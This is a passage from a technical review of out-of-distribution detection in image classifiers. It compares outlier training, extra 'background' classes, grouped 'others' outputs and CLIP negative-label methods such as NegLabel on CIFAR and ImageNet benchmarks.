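During training, an inclusion score measures whether a picture is inside a class's ball. If the n features of a class's pictures were independent and normally distributed around its centre with a variance of 1, the squared distance from the centre, d², would follow a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. The inclusion score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the picture's d². With 128 features, the score falls steeply at the edge of the ball, from 0.98 at a distance of 9.8 to 0.50 at 11.3 and 0.03 at 12.6.

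The loss has three parts:

1. The usual cross-entropy teaches the network to choose the right centre.
2. Each outlier adds −log(1 − I), where I is its inclusion score for the nearest centre. At a distance of 9.8 this penalty is about 4.2, and at 12.6 it is only 0.03.
3. Each correctly classified familiar picture adds −log I, which pulls it into its own class's ball.

Cho and Choo used ImageNet pictures as outliers, leaving out classes that appeared in their tests. They compared their method with uniform-target training, energy training and a loss that makes the features of outliers small. The table gives the AUROC:

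| Known classes | Unfamiliar classes | Uniform targets | Energy | Small features | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 92.3% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | The other 180 | 77.1% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 78.5% |

The distance method came first each time, but its lead depends partly on tuning. The CIFAR-10 result in the first row uses the best of five weights tried for the extra loss terms, and the Tiny ImageNet result uses a different weight. With the Tiny ImageNet weight, the CIFAR-10 figure would be 93.6%, below the 94.2% for small features. None of the four methods is an ordinary extra class, so the experiment doesn't show whether distances would work better than an extra class.

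It does provide better evidence that outliers can help with near images. In the first and third rows, the familiar and unfamiliar pictures come from the same collection, so a network can't separate them by style. Without outliers, the distance classifier's AUROC was only 75.7% on the CIFAR-10 split and 62.9% on Tiny ImageNet. It is unclear why outliers helped so much more here than in Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test. Six broad classes may be easier to separate from everything else than 100 narrow ones, and the two tests also used different outliers.

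### Results from 2025 and 2026

In recent benchmarks, methods that train on outliers still perform better, though not in every test. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with each method under the OpenOOD v1.5 rules. The table gives the usual FPR95 for some of these methods. T2FNorm, which needs no outliers, rescales the network's features during training.

| Method | Uses outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
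|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | no | 48.2% | 31.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| T2FNorm | no | 26.5% | 12.8% | 58.5% | 51.3% |
| Uniform targets | yes | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| Extra class | yes | 22.6% | 14.4% | 30.5% | 51.1% |
| AOE | yes | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% |

The extra class and uniform targets again perform similarly. Uniform targets have a lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10, and the extra class has a lower one on CIFAR-100. On far images, T2FNorm does about as well as either, so outliers provide little advantage there over a good method that doesn't need them.

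The large advantage on near images needs caution because the training outliers and one of the two near test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, although they showed different classes. If the CIFAR-100 network with an extra class detected every Tiny ImageNet picture, its average FPR95 of 30.5% across the two sets would mean 61% on CIFAR-10 pictures, which is no better than the plain classifier's average. With 200 ImageNet classes and near test sets from other collections, the extra class beat the largest-probability baseline by only about three points.

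Wan and colleagues propose AOE, a variant of uniform-target training. They argue that uniform targets discard useful information, since a school bus is more like a truck than a cat. AOE divides the network's logits for an outlier by a number T, called the temperature, and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and ship, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 into targets of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The network learns to be less confident but can still give "cat" the highest probability. Training also adjusts T, which settled between 1.5 and 2 before falling slightly.

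As a check, Wan and colleagues labeled outliers with random known classes. On CIFAR-10, this worked almost as well as uniform targets, with an FPR95 of 20.5% on near images and 15.5% on far ones. This is expected because a network that can't predict a random label does best by giving every class the same probability.

The choice of network can matter much more than the choice of loss. With uniform targets and CIFAR-100 as the known classes, FPR95 on far images was 54.8% for the ResNet-18 and 36.3% for a Wide ResNet. This 18.5-point difference is five times the gap between uniform targets and the extra class, which is another reason to distrust comparisons that copy figures from a different paper.

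The comparison includes only two simple scores for already trained classifiers, so it doesn't establish that outlier training beats every such method. Methods that don't use outliers also vary widely in performance. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100 one of them, MDSEns, had an AUROC of 46.7% on near images, worse than guessing, and 66.5% on far ones.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Fan and Yezzi's noise class raised ordinary accuracy by 0.62 points. With real photographs as outliers, the effect has ranged from a small gain to a loss of more than a point:

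| Test | Known classes | No outliers | Uniform targets | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 76.8% | 76.0% |

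Bitterwolf and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that every outlier-trained method was more accurate than the plain classifier, or their suggestion that outliers lead to better features. Training with uniform targets slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, and energy training reduced it by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on CIFAR-100. The extra class raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.45 points, or 45 test images, which could be chance.

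The accuracy losses of 1.2 and 1.3 points in Wan and colleagues' tests are several times the standard deviation between runs, so they are probably real. If the network could assign pictures to the extra class during the accuracy test, the losses might come from familiar pictures it put there. Otherwise, the extra class must have made the network worse at choosing among the known classes.

Training on outliers can lower accuracy much more when familiar objects look different from the training pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with uniform targets on Tiny ImageNet outliers and one without outliers. On datasets with the same classes but pictures of a different style or quality, training on outliers lowered accuracy by more than 10%. An extra class might also lower accuracy by rejecting an unusual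 picture of a cat that an ordinary classifier would label correctly.

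## Does it work with a thousand classes and in practical systems?

On full-size photographs with many known classes, training an extra class on outlier images helps a classifier reject similar images but does little for other kinds. Suitable outliers are also hard to find at this scale. To avoid that search, one method treats the known classes as outliers for one another, and another uses words instead of outlier images.

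### Finding pictures that show none of the known classes

Suppose a random web photograph has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing any particular class, independently of the others. About 5% of random photographs would then show at least one of 50 known classes, and 63% would show at least one of 1,000. An engineer who collects random photographs as outliers for a large classifier may therefore have to identify and discard most of them.

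That decision is difficult even for ImageNet's own validation set of 50,000 photographs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) describes a search of this set for pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The researchers checked 2,597 pictures that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class. Its annotators had marked only 474 of them as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. Three trained annotators reviewed the disputed pictures together. Some showed known classes, and others stayed ambiguous.

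In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-O from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They deleted the pictures of the usual 1,000 classes and kept the remaining ones that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. Graduate students memorised the class lists to help select 2,000 clear pictures by hand, because many photographs show more than one object. With a ResNet-50, the largest-probability baseline had an AUPR of 16.2%, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The score is low partly because the researchers chose pictures that fool this kind of network.

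They did not test an extra class on ImageNet-O, noting that a neural network needs additional outlier data to learn one. They also left out uniform-target training because it had not worked on full-size ImageNet pictures in the Outlier Exposure experiments, although it had worked on Tiny ImageNet.

Detection without outliers also gets harder as the number of classes grows. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained networks on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 photographs per class. The baseline's average FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. With more known classes, an unfamiliar picture is more likely to resemble one of them.

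### Background pictures from another collection

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes with background images from Places, a collection of scene photographs. They trained another on 217 Places classes with background images from ImageNet. They removed the classes that appear in both collections.

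They call the method background class regularization, but it has no extra output. It is uniform-target training with an added penalty that separates outliers from familiar pictures by the size of their features. The table gives the AUROC of the largest-probability score:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | No outliers | Background images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 97.6% | 90.5% |
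| 500 from ImageNet | Places | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| 500 from ImageNet | The other ImageNet classes | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| 217 from Places | Gaussian noise | 75.8% | 99.2% |
| 217 from Places | ImageNet | 60.4% | 86.0% |
| 217 from Places | The other Places classes | 58.9% | 60.0% |

The background images helped most with unfamiliar pictures from their own collection. The gain was about one point on unseen classes from the known collection. As with the small images, the network may have learned to tell the two collections apart without learning much about images outside its classes.

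On ImageNet, a better scoring method helped more than the outliers did. ODIN, a method from Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters each picture before scoring it. Without any outliers, it raised the AUROC on unseen ImageNet classes from 78.5% to 85.2%, and adding background images raised it only to 85.6%. On Places, however, ODIN without outliers did slightly worse on real pictures than random guessing would.

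Roady and colleagues conclude that background images can help if suitable ones exist, but that finding them is impractical for large classifiers.

### An extra class on ImageNet

A group at the University of Zurich tested an actual extra class on full-size ImageNet photographs. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, divided ImageNet classes into known classes, outlier classes for training, and unseen classes that appear only in the test:

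| Test | Known classes | Outlier classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
| Hunting dogs | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| Mixed | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same sort | 164 of the same sort |

The tests use some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as outliers, so none has more than 151 known classes. Because all the pictures come from ImageNet, a network cannot tell outliers from known classes by differences between datasets.

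In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison and renamed the background class a "garbage" class. They trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs with each method and used the largest known-class probability as the familiarity score. For the network with an extra class, this score is s2.

Their main measure combines detection with classification. They set the threshold so that it accepts a given share of unfamiliar pictures, then count the known-class pictures that the network both accepts and labels correctly. Higher is better. With 10% of unfamiliar pictures accepted, the results were:

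| Test | Unfamiliar pictures | No outliers | Extra class | Uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | New pictures of the outlier classes | 44.1% | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| All dogs | Unseen classes | 54.9% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Hunting dogs | New pictures of the outlier classes | 33.9% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
| Hunting dogs | Unseen classes | 44.0% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Mixed | New pictures of the outlier classes | 43.3% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
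| Mixed | Unseen classes | 54.0% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

The extra class gained 12 to 18 points on new pictures of the outlier classes. On unseen classes, its results ranged from 4.3 points worse than the plain network to 0.9 points better. Uniform targets did better in every row, but their advantage over the plain network also shrank on unseen classes, to about three points in the mixed test.

The hunting-dog result for the extra class is unreliable. Palechor and colleagues report 33.9% on unseen classes, while Bisgin and colleagues report 39.7% for what appears to be the same training. That difference is larger than the gap between the extra class and the plain network in the table.

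The extra class also slightly lowered ordinary accuracy, by 1.2 points for all dogs, 2.7 for hunting dogs and 0.2 for the mixed classes. Bisgin and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing only the known-class outputs, so rejected pictures cannot explain the drop. If the drop is real, the network became worse at choosing among the known classes. But the differences could be due to chance, since the tests used 1,500 pictures of hunting dogs and 5,800 of all dogs.

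Some changes without an outlier loss worked about as well. When Bisgin and colleagues scored pictures by the plain network's largest logit instead of its largest probability, the result on unseen classes rose from 54.9% to 65.6% for all dogs and from 44.0% to 50.1% for hunting dogs. In the mixed test, it fell from 54.0% to 51.9%.

Stopping training early had a similar effect in one case. Palechor and colleagues used held-out pictures of known and outlier classes to choose when to stop. For all dogs, this selected the plain network after 20 epochs instead of 120. It scored 66.4% on unseen classes, and its ordinary accuracy was only about a point lower than after 120 epochs. On hunting dogs, the same procedure lowered the plain network's result from 44.3% to 38.4%.

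### How much should the outliers count?

The Zurich comparison gives the extra class a disadvantage, because the outliers had far less weight in its loss. An extra class usually has many more pictures than any known class, and a network can then lower its loss by concentrating on the largest class. Palechor and colleagues therefore weighted each picture by its class:

w_c = N / (C · N_c)

Here N is the number of training pictures, C is the number of outputs and N_c is the number of pictures in class c. In the all-dogs test, a typical dog class has about 1,000 pictures and the extra class has 69,680 outliers. The weights are about 1.59 for a dog picture and 0.023 for an outlier, so an outlier counts about one-seventieth as much.

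All the outliers together then count as much as one kind of dog. That corresponds to a λ of 1/116, or about 0.009, in the earlier loss formula. For uniform targets, the researchers weighted every picture equally, which corresponds to a λ of 0.60. On CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that detection with an extra class was clearly worse when λ was 0.25 or less.

Palechor and colleagues suspected their weighting was too drastic. Bisgin and colleagues acknowledge the difference but also think forcing all outliers into one part of the feature space is a poor idea in itself. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Neither would explain why uniform targets gained so little on unseen classes in the mixed test.

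The same weighting has a different effect when some known classes are rare. Suppose a rare skin condition has 10 training pictures, and 20 of the 2,000 outliers look nearly identical to them. Without weighting, an ideal network gives such a picture a probability of 10/30, or 0.33, for the condition and 0.67 for the extra class, so it rejects patients who have the condition. With weighting, each of the 10 pictures counts 200 times as much as an outlier. The probability of the condition rises to 2,000/2,020, or 0.99, and the network now accepts the lookalikes too. To avoid both mistakes, the network needs features that distinguish the condition from its lookalikes.

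Giving the outliers separate classes helped in the skin-disease system cited by Bitterwolf and colleagues. The Zurich group did not try this, but it would also have made the outliers count for more in their test. If each of the 67 outlier classes had its own output and the weighting stayed the same, the outliers together would count as much as 67 kinds of dog, and λ would rise from 0.009 to 0.58.

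### Using the known classes as outliers for one another

Huang and Li train without outside pictures by dividing the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight groups, such as animals, artifacts and plants. Each group has its own softmax with an extra output called "others". A photograph of a dog is labeled "dog" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven, so every training picture serves as an outlier for most of the groups.

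The loss is the sum of the eight cross-entropies. To label a picture, the network compares the known classes in all the groups and chooses the one with the highest probability. The familiarity score depends on the smallest "others" probability:

S(x) = −min over groups k of p_others,k(x)

A familiar picture should have a low "others" probability in its own group, while an unfamiliar one should have a high probability in all of them. In this made-up example with three groups:

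| Picture | Animals | Artifacts | Plants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.05 |
| Unfamiliar texture | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Unfamiliar animal | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.30 |

The first three numeric columns are "others" probabilities. A threshold of −0.5 accepts the dog and rejects the texture, but it also accepts the unfamiliar animal. The animal group learned "others" from artifacts and plants, so its training didn't specifically teach it to reject animals missing from its list.

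Huang and Li tested the method on plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and a collection of textures, using pictures that don't overlap with the ImageNet classes. The table gives the usual FPR95. KL matching compares a picture's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each known class.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
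| Largest probability | 63.7% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 77.0% |
| Energy | 64.9% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 80.9% | 71.0% |
| KL matching | 27.4% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 49.7% | 54.3% |
| Groups with "others" | 9.3% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 60.4% | 40.0% |

None of these methods uses outside outliers. The grouped network did best on every test set except textures, and it scaled better than the baseline. When the number of known classes grew from 50 to 1,000, its FPR95 on iNaturalist rose by 4.8 points, compared with 42.3 for the baseline.

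For these results, the researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only its last layer, so the improvement did not come from better features. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same with groups (75.16%) as without (75.20%). When they also trained earlier layers, accuracy improved but detection sometimes got worse. They suspect the network then fits the known labels too closely.

The groups can be made without a dictionary or an expert. Grouping the classes by the similarity of their features gave an average FPR95 about 18 points below the baseline. Even random groups beat the baseline on three of the four collections, but they lowered accuracy by about a point compared with the original groups.

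### Words in place of outlier images

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet, can classify pictures into classes described only by words. One part of the model turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a label such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP assigns the picture the label whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. An engineer can add a label without retraining the model.

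Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use this to add thousands of "negative" labels, words for things other than the known classes. Their method, NegLabel, gives a picture the score

S = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(cosine/τ) over the known labels and B is the same sum over the negative labels. They set τ to 0.01, because CLIP's cosines lie close together, typically around 0.3 for a matching picture and label and 0.1 for a mismatch. With this setting, a cosine that is higher by 0.01 multiplies a label's contribution by 2.72.

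Suppose the known labels are "cat" and "dog" and the negative labels are "teapot", "glacier" and "sofa". The cosines are made up:

| Photograph | cat | dog | teapot | glacier | sofa | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.9996 |
| Teapot | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Fox | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The teapot gets a low score because "teapot" is among the negative labels. The fox looks familiar because "dog" fits it better than any negative label does. If the list also included "fox", with a cosine of 0.29, the fox's score would fall to 0.02.

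The score is the total probability of the known labels in one large softmax, so it corresponds to s1 in a network with thousands of reject outputs. The negative labels don't change the ranking of the known ones, so the boundary between "cat" and "dog" stays where it was, as it does when you add an extra output to a frozen network.

### How NegLabel chooses and combines the words

Jiang and colleagues take nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keep the 10,000 that are farthest from the known labels:

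1. Calculate the cosine between a candidate word and each known label, and reverse its sign to get a distance.
2. Sort the distances and take the one at the 5th percentile. With 1,000 known labels, this is roughly the distance to the 50th closest label.
3. Keep the 10,000 words for which this distance is largest.

Using the 5th percentile instead of the smallest distance prevents a few unusual known labels from ruling out many useful words. It also allows a word to be selected even if it is very close to a few known labels.

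A simplified model helps explain why using many negative labels is useful. Suppose each label matches a familiar picture with a probability of 1% and an unfamiliar one with a probability of 1.2%, independently of the other labels, and the detector counts matches. With 1,000 labels, familiar pictures average 10 matches and unfamiliar ones 12, with standard deviations of more than 3, so FPR95 is about 82%. With 10,000 labels, the averages rise to 100 and 120 but the standard deviations only to about 10 and 11, so FPR95 falls to about 37%.

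Real words overlap in meaning, and the negative labels added later are closer to the known labels. In the ImageNet experiments, the average FPR95 was 36.1% with 1,000 negative labels, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000.

A long list also increases the risk that a negative label will match a familiar picture by chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the 10,000 labels into 100 groups, calculate S for each group and average the results. Suppose all the negative labels have a cosine of 0.19 with the cat photograph, except for one accidental match of 0.29. With a single list, that match lowers the cat's score from 0.45 to 0.20. With groups, it lowers the average only from 0.99 to 0.98. Averaging also dilutes correct matches between unfamiliar pictures and negative labels, so an unfamiliar picture must also fit the known labels poorly to get a low score.

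Grouping lowered the average FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%. The choice of words mattered more, since FPR95 was 34.7% with groups but randomly chosen words.

### Results with 1,000 known classes

Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel on the four collections that Huang and Li had used. MCM is a similar detector that uses only the known labels and takes the largest probability as its score. The table again gives the usual FPR95:

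| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, known labels only | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |

NegLabel also did better than several methods that first fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, the best of which averaged 37.9%. Its average is well below the 40.0% of the network with grouped classes, but that comparison involves different models. CLIP has learned from a vast range of captioned pictures, probably including many plants and scenes like the ones in the test. An engineer can set up the detector with words instead of outlier images, but the words work only because CLIP has already learned what the things they name look like.

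The running cost is low. Choosing the words takes a few minutes, and scoring a picture against all 10,000 takes about a millisecond.

NegLabel can be weaker when the unfamiliar pictures also come from ImageNet. With 100 known ImageNet classes and 10 unfamiliar ones, its FPR95 was 40.2%, compared with 60.0% for MCM. In similar tests with only 10 or 20 known classes, NegLabel's FPR95 was 5.1% or less.

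### Choosing better words

Choosing negative words involves much the same trade-off as choosing outlier images. Words far in meaning from the known classes do little to help detect unfamiliar images that resemble those classes, but words that are too close may match images of the known classes themselves. Several successors to NegLabel try to choose better words.

One approach is to use broader words. *NegRefine* (2025) describes an earlier method, CSP, that combines adjectives with general nouns such as "creature" or "item". A phrase like "spotted creature" can match many unfamiliar animals whose exact names are not on the list, though it can also match a known one.

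A second problem is that NegLabel compares words with words when it builds the list but compares pictures with words when it scores. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) criticises this mismatch. "Leash", for example, might be far enough from "dog" as a word to make the list but still match many photographs of dogs. *TINS* (2026) addresses the problem by selecting words using the average features of a few training photographs from each known class. Jiang and colleagues had considered comparing words with pictures but wanted a method that needs no training images.

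*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports better results than NegLabel on the ImageNet benchmark. It also shows that a larger model alone makes little difference to NegLabel. With a larger version of CLIP and higher-resolution pictures, NegLabel's average FPR95 on the four collections was 23.8%, 1.6 points lower than in the original test.

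Other methods adapt the words to the pictures that arrive in use. *ANTS* (2025) stores test pictures that are probably unfamiliar. A multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, describes them, and the descriptions become negative labels. For near images, the method finds the known classes that look most like recent test pictures, and the language model suggests similar things that are not known classes. If "dog" were a known class, it might suggest "fox", the word missing from the example above.

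With this adaptation, if the system wrongly stores a photograph of a dog as unfamiliar, the language model will describe a dog, and the detector will then tend to reject other dogs. An extra class has the same problem when its training outliers include pictures of known classes.

### Object detectors

The background class is most common in object detectors, which find and label several objects in one photograph. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region. Roady and colleagues explain that the classifier needs a way to handle ambiguous regions, and that an extra output is a common solution.

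Outliers are easy to find for object detectors, because a training photograph contains many regions without a labelled object. These regions come from the same photographs as the known objects, so the network can't use differences between datasets to tell them apart. But they mostly show scenery, surfaces and parts of objects, so the network can do well on the background class in training by recognising that a region contains no complete object. A detector trained on cows and horses may therefore label a deer "horse", since a deer has a clear outline, legs and fur.

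*NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to detectors that match regions of a picture to words. A language model proposes the negative labels, and the method keeps those least similar to the known labels. An unfamiliar object can then match a negative label instead of a known class or empty background, but keeping the least similar labels again favours objects that are easy to tell from known ones.
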